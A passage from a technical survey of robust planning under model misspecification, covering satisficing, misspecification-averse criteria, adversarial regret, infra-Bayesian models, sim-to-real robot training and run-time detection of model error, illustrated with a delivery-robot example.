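Two plans from the section on model error show how the target works in an MDP. The early plan earns 0.5 at every step and is worth 50 in the model. The late plan earns 1 per step after 60 steps and is worth 54.7 in the model. The distance here is the largest total variation distance at any state and action, and the possible outcomes include a worthless state.

| Target | Fragility of the early plan | Fragility of the late plan | Choice |
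|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2,314 | 3,586 | Early |
| 49 | 3,649 | 4,599 | Early |
| 50 | 4,950 | 4,927 | Late |
| 52 | Infinite | Finite | Late |

The slopes are large because an error of 1 would ruin the plan at the first step. With a target of 45 and an error of 0.005 per step, the early plan is worth at least $45 - 2{,}314 \times 0.005 = 33.4$. A high target reverses the choice because it leaves the early plan no room for loss.

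An ordinary robust planner would also take the late plan for an uncertainty set with a radius below 0.0015, and the early plan for a larger one. Choosing the target therefore amounts to choosing the radius. In *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, Kurtz and van Parys (2026) prove that, under certain convexity conditions, some satisficing solution also solves an ordinary robust problem for some radius. They call satisficing "robust formulations in disguise". They also point out that satisficing can fail when losses grow without limit even for small errors, because no finite slope then meets the definition. This cannot happen with bounded returns and total variation distance, as long as the model's own value lies above the target.

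Satisficing is still useful, because a hospital may know exactly what result it needs even if it can't say how wrong its model is. The equivalence means that satisficing doesn't find a new kind of plan in these problems, but it offers a different way to choose one and a guarantee that extends beyond the radius of the uncertainty set.

### The two routes and the unit of distance

Suppose the delivery robot's owner asks for a success rate of $\tau = 0.80$. The nominal rates are 0.95 for the short route and 0.90 for the long one. The distance is total variation, which for a single trip is the difference between two success probabilities. For a route with nominal rate $\hat p$ and a true rate $p$ below the target, the slope must be at least $(\tau - p)/(\hat p - p)$. This ratio is largest at $p = 0$, so the fragility is $\tau/\hat p$.

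However, a difference of 0.05 doesn't mean the same thing on both routes. The model's interval for the short route reaches down to 0.80, which is 0.15 below the nominal rate, while the long route's interval reaches only 0.02 below. A planner might therefore divide each route's error by that route's own uncertainty, 0.15 for the short route and 0.02 for the long one, which multiplies the fragilities by the same numbers.

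| Route | Nominal success | Fragility, plain distance | Unit of uncertainty | Fragility, scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.95 | 0.842 | 0.15 | 0.126 |
| Long | 0.90 | 0.889 | 0.02 | 0.018 |

The short route wins with plain distance, and the long route wins by a factor of seven with scaled distance. This does not depend on the target. For any target up to 0.90, plain distance favours the route with the higher nominal rate, which a planner with no concern for robustness would also choose. The result flips if the long route's unit is less than $0.90/0.95$, or about 95 percent, of the short route's, so it is enough to believe that the long route's estimate is slightly more reliable.

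Scaling changes the ranking but not the guarantees. A loss of 0.126 per unit of 0.15 equals a loss of 0.842 per unit of probability. On ice, the short route's success rate is 0.60, which is 0.35 below nominal, and the long route's is 0.50, which is 0.40 below. The guarantees are $0.80 - 0.842 \times 0.35 = 0.51$ and $0.80 - 0.889 \times 0.40 = 0.44$, and both hold. In scaled units, ice moves the short route by 2.3 units and the long route by 20, because the long route's unit comes from its narrow interval. The scaled planner therefore treats an icy ramp as very remote.

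### A price for leaving the set

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues start from a set $Q$ of structured models, meaning models that somebody has scientific or practical reasons to propose. The planner suspects that all of them are wrong. Every other distribution $p$ is an unstructured model, with no story behind it, which the planner considers only as a way in which the structured ones might fail. If $u(f)$ is the utility of plan $f$, which depends on the state of the world, the value of the plan is

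$$V(f) = \min_{p} \Big\{ \mathbb E_p[u(f)] + \min_{q \in Q} c(p,q) \Big\}.$$

The minimum runs over all distributions. The cost $c(p,q)$ is zero only for $p = q$, so nature can use any model in $Q$ for free and has to pay to use one outside it. Because $V(f)$ is a minimum, it is no larger than the expression in braces for the true distribution $p^*$. This gives the guarantee

$$\mathbb E_{p^*}[u(f)] \ge V(f) - \min_{q \in Q} c(p^*,q).$$

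The user has to choose $Q$ and the cost. A common choice is relative entropy multiplied by a positive number $\lambda$. The criterion then fixes the slope $\lambda$ and maximizes the level, while satisficing fixes the level and minimizes the slope. With relative entropy the planner also doesn't have to search through the unstructured models, because the inner minimization has a closed form:

$$V(f) = \min_{q \in Q} \Big\{ -\lambda \log \mathbb E_q\big[e^{-u(f)/\lambda}\big] \Big\}$$

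The exponential gives bad results extra weight, and more so when $\lambda$ is small. A small $\lambda$ therefore expresses a strong fear that the models are wrong. The two actions from before show the effect, with a single structured model and the results as utilities:

| $\lambda$ | Value of the action with results 0, 5 and 10 | Value of the action with results 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 6.00 | 5.50 |
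| 20 | 5.64 | 5.49 |
| 10 | 5.28 | 5.49 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 5.38 |
| Towards 0 | 0 | 5 |

The choice changes at a $\lambda$ of about 14. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the penalty excludes models outside $Q$, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that the criterion becomes the ordinary worst case over $Q$. The closed form also shows that as $\lambda$ approaches zero, the value falls to the worst result that has positive probability under at least one structured model. Relative entropy again leaves out results that every model in $Q$ rules out, so the guarantee gives no bound if one of them can occur.

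The choice between the two routes does not depend on $\lambda$. A trip has only two possible results, so a route's value depends only on its probability of success and rises with it. With the intervals as structured models, the criterion uses success probabilities of 0.80 for the short route and 0.88 for the long one, so it selects the long route at every $\lambda$. It selects the short route if only the nominal rates are used.

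The same price can apply at every step of a plan. For a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$, the planner solves

$$W^{\pi}(s) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{q \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \Big\{ -\lambda \log \sum_{s'} q(s')\, e^{-W^{\pi}(s')/\lambda} \Big\},$$

which is the robust Bellman equation for a fixed policy with the closed form in place of the average. Applying the one-step guarantee at each state along the way gives

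$$V^{\pi}_P(s_0) \ge W^{\pi}(s_0) - \lambda\, \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t+1} \min_{q \in \mathcal P(s_t,a_t)} D\big(P(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)\,\|\,q\big)\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 10$, the return falls at most 0.19 below $W^{\pi}(s_0)$ if the true kernel is always within 0.001 of the set in relative entropy.

### What the axioms require

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from conditions on how a planner ranks plans. They distinguish two rankings. One contains only the judgments that the planner could defend to others, and it may leave some pairs of plans unranked. The other has to settle every choice, because in the end the planner must do something. Four conditions connect the two rankings with each other and with the set $Q$:

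- Consistency: where the defensible ranking gives an answer, the planner's choice follows it.
- Caution: where it does not rank an uncertain plan at least as high as a sure result, the planner opts for the sure result.
- Objective coherence: if all structured models agree that two plans are certain to have the same results, the defensible ranking treats them as equal.
- Subjective coherence: the structured models and their mixtures are exactly the ones the planner takes seriously. To take a model seriously means never to choose a plan over a sure result that would be strictly better if the model were true.

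Under technical conditions such as continuity, a planner satisfies all of these if and only if its choices follow the criterion for some utility and some cost. Under further axioms, the same cost applies when $Q$ changes. One of these axioms requires that narrowing $Q$ never overturns a defensible judgment.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a planner neutral to misspecification if the planner ranks one plan at least as high as another whenever the first has at least as high an average under every structured model. They prove that a planner who uses the criterion is neutral exactly when the criterion reduces to the worst case over $Q$, which is ordinary robust planning. In the table, the planner with $\lambda = 10$ is not neutral, because the planner takes the second action even though the first has the higher average under the only structured model.

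Caution is the condition that critics are most likely to reject, because it makes the planner judge a plan by the worst case when the models disagree. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues have since extended the analysis to a broader class of criteria that includes a Bayesian one. The axioms show that a planner who fears misspecification can be consistent, but they do not establish whether a plan will succeed. The cost function, and therefore $\lambda$, depends on the planner's attitude.

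### Close to the best robust plan at every radius

The rules so far require the user to supply a slope, a target or a penalty. Kurtz and van Parys consider predictions from machine learning, which are often accurate but have no useful limit on their error, so any single radius is a guess. They compare a plan with the best robust plan for each radius and try to keep the difference small for all radii at once.

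Let $\underline V^{\pi}_{\rho}$ be the worst value of a policy over all kernels within distance $\rho$ of the model. The adversarial regret of the policy at that radius is

$$A(\pi,\rho) = \max_{\pi'} \underline V^{\pi'}_{\rho} - \underline V^{\pi}_{\rho}.$$

Globalized adversarial regret optimization looks for the policy with the smallest $\alpha$ such that $A(\pi,\rho) \le \alpha\,\varphi(\rho)$ for every radius in a given range. If the truth lies at a distance $\rho^*$ within that range, the policy achieves at least the best robust value for that radius minus $\alpha\,\varphi(\rho^*)$, even if the planner doesn't know $\rho^*$. The user chooses the distance, the range of radii and the rate function $\varphi$. A constant $\varphi$ limits the gap in absolute terms. In cost-minimization problems, setting $\varphi$ to the best robust cost limits the gap as a percentage. However, $\alpha$ may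 be large, which means that no single policy does well across the whole range.

For the two routes, plain distance makes the problem trivial, because the short route has the better worst case at every radius. With scaled distance, the worst cases at radius $\rho$ are $0.95 - 0.15\rho$ for the short route and $0.90 - 0.02\rho$ for the long one. For radii from 0 to 1 and a constant $\varphi$, the short route is at most 0.08 behind the best choice (at radius 1), and the long route at most 0.05 (at radius 0). If the robot chooses at random and takes the short route on 38 percent of trips, it is never more than 0.031 behind. Neither the nominal planner nor a robust planner with a fixed radius would produce this mixture. For radii up to 2, the best mixture takes the short route on only 19 percent of trips, and the largest gap grows to 0.040.

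This regret compares a decision with the best one for each radius, whereas the older kind compares it with the best one for each possible truth. In an example from Kurtz and van Parys about locating a service hub, minimizing the older regret selected a location with a worse worst case than the nominal solution at every radius.

In another experiment, the task was to choose how much of each of 50 items to buy to meet a requirement at the lowest cost, with uncertain prices. In the tests with normally distributed prices, ordinary robust optimization gave a good balance of average and worst cost only with very small uncertainty sets. Those sets contained none of the price vectors in the training data, so the guarantee covered none of them. Most settings of the new method gave a better balance than the other methods. Satisficing came close, but its results depended heavily on the target.

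The comparison has limits. For each method, Kurtz and van Parys picked the settings that had produced the best worst-case results in preliminary runs. The test prices also came from the same distribution as the training prices, so the experiment measured how the methods perform under ordinary variation around a well-estimated average. It did not test them under a change in the distribution, which is what the guarantee is meant for.

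### Models that leave part of the world open

An agent that is smaller than its environment can't hold a complete model of it, so Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory lets each hypothesis describe only part of the environment. A partial model might include only the claim that the short route succeeds with probability at least 0.80 after any history, leaving the weather, the other corridors and the people in the building unconstrained.

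Mathematically, such a model is the set of all environments in which the statement is true, including ones too complicated to write down. The agent values a policy by its worst case over this set, as a robust planner does. It can hold many partial models at once, each with a weight, and lower the weight of those that its observations contradict. When it updates, it also tracks the reward its policy would have received in situations that did not arise, so that a plan that was best at the start is still best later.

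If the truth agrees with at least one of the agent's partial models and no early mistake is irrecoverable, the theory aims to guarantee that the agent's long-run return approaches at least the best worst-case return for that model. The agent doesn't need to be told which model to rely on. On ice, the statement that the long route always succeeds with probability at least 0.88 is false. An agent that also considers the statement "the short route always succeeds with probability at least 0.55" can fall back on it and secure 0.55.

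The true environment still has to lie in one of the sets. If every statement the agent considers is false on ice, it has no guarantee about its return there. Partial models make coverage easier to achieve, because a weaker statement is true in more environments, but they also lower the worst-case return. A model with no statements is true in every environment, but its worst case is the lowest possible return.

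### Whether the assumption has only moved

One could object that all of these rules except the infra-Bayesian theory, which keeps the set, only replace a modelling assumption about the set with one about the distance.

| Rule | What the user fixes | What the planner optimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Globalized robust optimization | Inner and outer set, distance, slope | The level promised in the inner set |
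| Robust satisficing | Nominal model, distance, target | The slope |
| Misspecification criterion | Structured models, cost function | The value after the cost |
| Globalized adversarial regret | Nominal model, distance, range of radii, rate function | The gap to the best robust plan |

The two routes support the objection, because the same target and the same nominal rates led to opposite choices depending on the unit in which the planner measured error. Treating every departure from the model as equally likely doesn't solve the problem. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if a planner allows for too many ways a model can be wrong, there may be little of value left to say about the decision.

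The best reply is that a wrong distance does less damage than a wrong set. When the true kernel lies outside an uncertainty set, the guaranteed value can be false, as the long route's 0.88 was on ice. The satisficing guarantee for the same route was true on ice with either unit of distance, because the inequality holds for every success rate. A poor choice of distance can make the planner pick a worse route, but it can't make the inequality false. With relative entropy, the inequality can become uninformative, though it remains true.

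That reply answers the objection to the guarantee but not the objection to the choice of plan. The guarantee of "at least 0.80 minus 0.889 times the error" is true, but the error is unknown. An owner who wants a number has to put a limit on the error, which brings back the uncertainty set. However, the owner can set that limit after the planner has chosen a plan, revise it when new evidence arrives, and see how much each revision changes the guarantee, all without replanning.

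To check whether the choice of plan depends on the distance used, the planner can run the rule with several reasonable distances. If they all select the same plan, it doesn't matter which of them is right. In the robot example they select different plans, and the choice depends on whether the long route's estimate deserves at least 5 percent more trust than the short route's. An engineer can investigate that by inspecting the ramp in January.

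## Tests in simulators and on robots, and detecting a wrong model in use

Roboticists rarely compute a worst case. A walking robot has dozens of continuous state variables, too many to divide into regions as the drone study did. Most roboticists use domain randomization instead. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new values for parameters such as friction, link masses and delays from chosen ranges, and a learning algorithm improves one policy across all these versions of the robot. The ranges serve as an uncertainty set. The designers hope that the coverage condition holds, meaning that the real robot will behave like one of the simulated versions.

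### Average against minimum

Let $\xi$ be the simulator's parameters and $\mu$ the distribution from which training draws them. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the best average,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{\xi \sim \mu}\big[V^{\pi}_{\xi}(s_0)\big],$$

where robust planning would take the minimum over $\xi$. If the delivery robot's simulator draws the usual mix of weather, training settles on the short route, where a worst-case planner takes the long one. The average also depends on how often training draws each condition. With wet and dry floors equally common, the short route averages only 0.89 and loses to the long route's 0.90.

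When results are averaged over simulators, having one that matches reality no longer guarantees much about real performance. Suppose a policy succeeds 95 percent of the time on average over ten equally likely simulators, one of which matches reality exactly. The real success rate may still be as low as 50 percent, since the policy could succeed every time in the other nine.

What theory there is compares the randomized policy with the best policy for the real system. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, restate a result that Chen and colleagues proved in 2022, with a tighter derivation. Reality is one of $M$ candidate simulators, training draws them uniformly, and an episode has $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Up to constants, the ideal randomized policy then loses at most

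$$M^3 \log(MH) \quad \text{or} \quad \sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}.$$

The first bound applies only if the simulators differ clearly from each other, and the second applies even if they don't. Both grow more slowly than $H$, so the bound on the loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. This is possible because the parameters stay fixed within an episode, so a policy with memory can use its early steps to identify which simulator it is in. The bounds are weak for ordinary problem sizes. With ten simulators, 1,000 steps and constants of 1, they are about 9,200 and 3,000, although total reward cannot exceed 1,000.

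Fickinger and colleagues study a variant that first fits the distribution of parameters to recorded transitions from the real system:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log \mathbb E_{\xi \sim p}\big[P_{\xi}(s' \mid s,a)\big]$$

As the data grow without limit, the fitted distribution provably shrinks to a single point, the true parameters. The proof assumes that the real system is one of the simulators and that no other distribution over parameters explains the data equally well. The second assumption fails for the delivery robot's short route. If the unknown parameter is the route's success rate, a constant rate of 0.95 and an even mixture of 0.92 and 0.98 give every recorded trip the same likelihood, so we can't tell from the log how wide the range should be.

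If the real system is not among the simulators, the fit selects the one closest to it in relative entropy. For example, if the simulator has no battery model, the fitted mass might be too high, to compensate for weak motors. The fitted model would predict well in conditions like those in the log, but it could be wrong elsewhere because a heavier robot also lands harder and slides differently.

### How wide to make the ranges

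*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compared three widths on TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 1.8 metres tall and weighs about 100 kg.

| Ranges | Variation in link mass and friction | Error in forward speed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ±20 percent | 0.345 m/s |
| Reference | ±40 percent | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | ±60 percent | 0.265 m/s |

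The wide ranges made the policy more cautious, which reduced its accuracy. The poor result for the narrow ranges is more surprising, because the errors apparently come from a test under nominal conditions, where a narrow range should be enough. But the policy was trained in Isaac Gym and tested in MuJoCo, a different physics simulator, so even the nominal test changed the dynamics slightly. The comparison doesn't show which width works best under larger changes.

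### Perturbing torques instead of parameters

Widening the parameter ranges helps only with errors that changing a parameter can reproduce. Cha and colleagues show that changing a parameter in the equations of motion, such as a link's mass, has the same effect as keeping it fixed and adding a torque that depends on the robot's state. Each draw of parameters corresponds to one such torque function, but the simulator's equations limit which functions can occur. For example, if the equations treat joints as rigid, no choice of masses and frictions will make a joint elastic.

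Their method generates the extra torques directly. At the start of an episode, it draws random weights for a small neural network that takes the robot's state as input and outputs a torque of up to 50 Nm for each joint and a force of up to 80 N on the body. The network is left untrained because it serves only as a source of varied functions. Half of the parallel simulations use one, and the other half run undisturbed so that the policy learns a proper gait. The only parameter the method randomizes is the delay between computing an action and carrying it out.

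Cha and colleagues compared it with ordinary randomization and with random force injection, an earlier method whose disturbances don't depend on the state. In one MuJoCo test they added a spring to every joint, although no policy had been trained with springs. The commanded walking speed was 0.8 m/s, and the table gives the average speeds in m/s.

| Test condition | Parameter randomization | Random force injection | Torque perturbation |
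|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Joint damping and friction at the training limits | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Unseen joint springs | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

The policy trained with ordinary randomization was already slow in the nominal test, so the springs account for only part of its deficit. Random force injection gives the more informative comparison, because its policy walked well until the springs were added. The policy trained with torque perturbation also lost more than half its speed. The springs have a stiffness of 250 Nm per radian, so a joint that turns more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) meets a torque above the 50 Nm cap used in training. The random networks cover a broader set of errors than the parameters do, but that set is still bounded.

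A second test combined soft, uneven ground with feet of a different shape and mass. All three policies trained with ordinary randomization fell within 6 seconds. The three trained with torque perturbation walked for the full 60 seconds, at an average of 0.47 m/s.

Tests on the real robot support the same conclusion. On a laboratory floor, all the methods followed commands about equally well. The researchers then fitted different feet that added 3 kg each, mounted extra batteries, and had the robot walk across a soft gym mat. Every policy trained with ordinary randomization fell, those trained with random force injection had mixed results, and every policy trained with torque perturbation got across. Three policies per method are enough for good evidence of a difference, but too few for a good estimate of how often the better method would fail.

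Cha and colleagues also widened all the parameter ranges by about 10 percent and ran 2,048 simulated robots for 20 seconds each. The success rate fell from 94.1 to 89.5 percent for ordinary randomization and from 99.7 to 98.4 percent for torque perturbation. This is a mild test of ordinary randomization. The range for link mass, for example, grew from 0.6–1.4 to 0.56–1.44 times the nominal value, so if the draws were uniform, about nine in ten still fell inside the old range. The test is harder for torque perturbation, because those policies had never trained with varied masses or frictions.

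### Safety limits outside the training range

A policy can finish its task while breaking a safety limit, which is harder to see than a fall. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with problems in which the policy must maximize its reward while keeping its expected total cost, for example from collisions, within a budget.

Ordinary randomization requires the average cost over the simulators to stay within the budget. This fails in a small example from As and colleagues. Two actions each lead either to a state with a reward and a cost of 1 at every step, or to one with neither. In every simulator, the more rewarding action leads to the first state with probability 0.51 and the other action with probability 0.50. In reality the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.51. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a budget of 9.69, the more rewarding action has an expected cost of exactly 9.69 in simulation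 but 9.88 in reality. The overrun is small, but sampling more simulators cannot remove it, because they all have the same error.

Their method, SPiDR, adds a penalty to the cost of each step:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

The method computes $v(s,a)$ by drawing several simulators, predicting the next state with each, and summing the variances of the state's components across these predictions. The policy then learns to avoid situations in which small changes to the parameters greatly change the predicted next state.

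The safety theorem covers a different penalty, based on the largest Wasserstein distance between any of the simulators and reality. Computing that distance requires knowing the real dynamics. As and colleagues show that $v$ can replace this distance if reality is close to the average of the simulators and the predictions have some minimum spread. If all the simulators predict the same wrong next state with little spread, $v$ and the penalty based on it are close to zero.

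Six simulated tasks differed between training and testing. In five of them, the test varied parameters that had stayed fixed in training, such as the length of a pole or the density of a robot's torso. In the sixth, a race car trained with a simplified model of its motion and was tested with one that included tire forces and detailed motor dynamics. Ordinary randomization and training in a single simulator both exceeded the cost budget in all six tasks. SPiDR stayed within the budget in all six, and was the only method to do so in the car task. RAMU, an existing robust method that trains in one simulator and estimates value pessimistically, did about as well as SPiDR on the benchmark tasks with robots and poles.

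The same contrast appeared on two real machines, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. On the Go1, a step counted as costly if any joint entered the outer quarter of its range. Randomized policies that met the budget in simulation exceeded it on the hardware, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it. RAMU followed its commands in only 12 percent of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest. As and colleagues suggest that the lack of randomization caused these falls.

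They also tried simpler remedies on the car. In simulation, widening the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not bring the cost within the budget. On the real car, training with a stricter budget lowered the cost, but not enough, even with a budget of zero. The zero-budget attempt failed partly because the training algorithm never found a policy with zero cost.

Trials on the real robot help set the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value and lowering it in successive trials until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first trial can be safe without any real data if the initial $\lambda$ is large enough, but choosing that value requires judging how wrong the simulators might be, as does setting the radius of an uncertainty set.

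### Mixing simulators

Another way to avoid the limits of one simulator is to train in several. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, trained humanoid policies in up to three physics simulators at once and tested them in MuJoCo, which none had used in training. The policies had to imitate 14 recorded motions, and an attempt failed if the body's average position error ever exceeded half a metre.

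| Training simulators | Success in IsaacGym | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 4 percent | 12 percent |
| IsaacSim | 14 percent | 4 percent |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 40 percent | 10 percent |
| IsaacGym | Used in training | 50 percent |
| All three | Used in training | 56 percent |

Lei and colleagues emphasize a gain of 52.8 percentage points in MuJoCo from using all three simulators instead of IsaacSim alone. The gain over IsaacGym alone is 6.4 points. Mixing IsaacSim and Genesis helped a great deal in tests in IsaacGym, but in MuJoCo the mixture did slightly worse than Genesis alone. Adding a simulator seems to help when it resembles the test environment in some way that the others do not.

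The theory behind the method treats each simulator's kernel as a point in space. Mixing the simulators with weights $w_i$ gives

$$P_w(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, P_i(s' \mid s,a),$$

and all such mixtures together form the convex hull of the simulators, like the triangle between three points. The nearest point of a triangle is never farther from reality than its nearest corner. Lei and colleagues assume that it is strictly closer, and conclude that some mixture has a smaller gap to reality than any single simulator.

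Sometimes this assumption is reasonable. If a foot slips on half its steps, and one simulator always predicts a slip and another never does, an even mixture is exactly right. But a mixture averages the simulators' probabilities, not their predicted positions. Suppose one simulator always puts the foot at 0 cm, another always puts it at 10 cm, and the true position is 5 cm. Every mixture of the two is 5 cm off in Wasserstein distance. A mixture can still have a smaller worst error than either simulator if they go wrong in different situations. If one is 10 cm off on soft ground and exact on hard ground, and the other is the reverse, the even mixture is never more than 5 cm off.

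The argument fails when all the simulators share an error. Suppose three simulators put the chance that a foot slips at 2, 4 and 5 percent, and the real chance is 10 percent. No mixture gives more than 5 percent, so the best choice is the third simulator alone, and equal weights do worse. A mixture also can't include an effect that every simulator omits, such as the battery's voltage drop. PolySim introduces some shared errors itself, because it deliberately gives every simulator the same description of the robot and makes their friction and motor settings as similar as possible. If the robot's mass is wrong in that description, it is wrong in every simulator.

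The theorem also does not show how to choose the weights without knowing reality. It describes a process that draws a new simulator at each step, whereas each training run stays in one simulator.

The researchers successfully deployed their policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training. Training had also used parameter randomization, and the paper reports no comparison on the robot with policies trained in one simulator. The deployment therefore shows that the combined method can work, but not how much mixing simulators contributed.

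### Tests inside and outside the set

In many experiments on robust planning, the researchers choose a set or a radius that contains the test environment and then check that the policy achieves its guaranteed return. Examples include the drone study's flights at masses within the planned range and Petrik and Russell's test with probabilities drawn from the method's own prior. If the theorem is right and its premises hold, such a test can fail only through a programming error or an unlucky sample. It is still worth running because it shows how far the guarantee lies below the actual performance, but it provides no evidence about misspecification.

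The tests on springs, tire forces and unfamiliar simulators provide only limited evidence about how a policy will perform in new conditions. The experimenters tested changes they had already thought of, and they kept each one small enough for some policy to succeed. A test on soft ground provides some evidence about other kinds of ground but little about a failing sensor. Someone who wants to rely on a policy in new conditions therefore also needs a way to detect during use that the model is wrong.

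### Checking the set against new observations

The clearest warning of a wrong model is a transition that every model in the set rules out, because observing it once shows that the true environment lies outside the set. Usually the set allows the transition but only with a low probability, so the robot has to count how often such unlikely transitions occur.

Suppose the set says that a route succeeds with probability at least $\underline p$ on every trip, whatever happened before. The robot starts with a score of 1 and picks a lower success rate $q$ that it wants to detect. After each trip it multiplies the score by

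$$\frac{1-q}{1-\underline p} \ \text{ after a failure}, \qquad \frac{q}{\underline p} \ \text{ after a success}.$$

Failures raise the score and successes lower it. As long as the set is right, the expected value of each factor is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the score then has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however long the robot operates, so 20 is a reasonable threshold for an alarm.

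If the set is wrong and the true rate is $q$, the logarithm of the score grows on average by $q\ln(q/\underline p) + (1-q)\ln\big((1-q)/(1-\underline p)\big)$ per trip. Dividing $\ln 20$ by this gives the approximate time to an alarm:

| Situation | Lowest success rate in the set | True rate | Trips until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route on ice | 0.88 | 0.50 | 7 |
| Short route in a wet season | 0.907 | 0.80 | 57 |
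| Short route, slightly worse than expected | 0.907 | 0.90 | 10,500 |

The robot can keep scores for several values of $q$ and raise an alarm when their average reaches 20, so it doesn't need to guess $q$ correctly. If the error is large, this delays the alarm by only a few trips. Small errors take very long to detect but do little harm per trip. The wet-season error is between these sizes, and by the time of the alarm the robot has failed about 11 deliveries, compared with about 6 if it had used the long route throughout.

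An overall score doesn't show errors that depend on history, such as the short route's lower success rate right after a failure. A separate score for trips that follow a failure would show them, but it would need more than 800 such trips, which would take about 17,000 trips in all.

After an alarm, the operator can re-estimate the set, and the choice of data matters more than the formula. Suppose 48 of the last 60 trips on the short route succeeded. Adding them to the original log of 1,000 trips gives an interval of [0.90, 0.98], and the robust planner would stay on the wet floor because the long route guarantees only 0.88. The 60 recent trips alone give [0.625, 0.975], and the planner switches to the long route. This interval is much wider, but it describes the current floor. After switching, the robot collects no more data on the short route, so it can't detect that the floor has dried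 unless it makes an occasional trial trip or somebody checks.

Cha and colleagues' humanoid has a different kind of monitor, a network that estimates the value of the robot's current state while it walks. This value indicates how safe the robot is. The estimate is available immediately, but the network learned from the same simulations as the policy, so it may be wrong in the same situations.

### Stopping before an unjustified action

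All these checks detect a problem only after something has gone wrong. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a policy that stops before taking an action its training data don't justify. The paper allows the new environment's dynamics to differ from the old one's in any way, so it uses no uncertainty set or radius.

The policy learns by imitating an expert. From the training environment, it has recordings of the expert's states and actions. From the new environment, it has only the states. This would be the situation of a company with full steering data from one city and only dashcam video from another. The two environments share the same states, actions and costs. The task is to produce a policy and a stopping rule that together meet two requirements for a small $\varepsilon$:

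- Completeness: in the training environment, the policy stops before the end of a run with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
- Soundness: in the new environment, its expected cost up to the point of stopping exceeds the expert's, under the same stopping rule, by at most $\varepsilon$.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone, by never stopping or by stopping at once.

The method is simplest when the expert's policy is deterministic. In that case, it keeps all candidate policies that agree with every recorded action, then picks one to carry out and a few others as validators. Before each action, the robot checks what each validator would do in the current state, and stops if any of them would act differently from the chosen policy.

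Suppose an operator has driven the delivery robot through one building and always slowed down at doors. Every door there has a yellow line on the floor, so "slow down at doors" and "slow down at yellow lines" both fit the data perfectly. In a second building, some doors have no line. If the robot follows the yellow-line rule and a validator follows the door rule, they disagree at a door without a line, and the robot stops in front of it.

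If the robot used every remaining candidate as a validator, it would stop far too often, because in a large class of policies at least one nearly always disagrees. Goel and colleagues show that a few validators are enough. Suppose an opponent draws a policy at random from some distribution, and the robot draws $K$ validators from the same distribution. In any recorded run, each of these $K+1$ policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the chosen policy. The opponent's policy is therefore strictly first with probability at most $1/(K+1)$, or 5 percent for 19 validators. The robot doesn't know the opponent's distribution, but the minimax theorem for two-player games implies that one way of drawing validators works against every opponent, including the expert's own policy, which is among the candidates because it agrees with its own recordings.

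The chosen policy has the same costs as the expert's until their actions first differ, so it can add little extra cost if a validator nearly always objects before then. The number $K$ doesn't depend on the length of the run, the number of states or the number of policies.

If the total cost of a run stays below a fixed limit, the amount of data needed grows with $\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. The bound for a simpler method, which decides separately at each step whether to continue, is $H^2$ times larger, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run. For runs of 1,000 steps, that is a factor of a million. When experts choose actions at random, a single disagreement means little, so the robot adds up the differences between the policies' action probabilities and stops when the total is too large. This requires more data, growing at least in proportion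 to $1/\varepsilon^3$. Another extension covers experts who are not in the policy class, with guarantees that weaken gradually.

An "arbitrary dynamics shift" means that the new environment can differ from the original by any amount, but someone must have recorded the expert in it. If the recordings come from a dry autumn and the robot runs on ice, the guarantee doesn't cover the conditions the robot faces. The method still assumes that the conditions of use match those in the second set of recordings, even though it has no uncertainty radius that could be set wrongly.

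The guarantee also compares the robot only with the expert, who may do badly in the new environment, and it doesn't limit how often the robot stops there. If the expert's recordings don't determine the right action in the first state, the robot may never set off and so deliver nothing, even though stopping is the correct response to the data.

The analysis counts costs only until the robot stops, so it assigns no cost to stopping. This suits a car that can pull over, but a drone above a crowd cannot simply stop, and a driver who has to take over at speed needs several seconds to understand the situation. In such cases designers have to supply a safe fallback, such as a hover or a slow descent, and that fallback also depends on a model.

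### Failures that come without warning

A run-time check can't detect a model error that hasn't yet affected the observations. Suppose a machine has an unmodelled 0.001 chance per step of breaking down permanently, with no symptoms beforehand. Until it breaks down, its record looks the same as that of a machine that never breaks. The first observation that reveals the error is the breakdown itself, which comes after 1,000 steps on average. Lowering the alarm threshold only produces more false alarms.

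Validators can help with some irreversible errors because they act before the robot does. They don't help if the expert would have done the same thing. For example, if the driver in the recordings and every validator would cross a bridge that is about to collapse, there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

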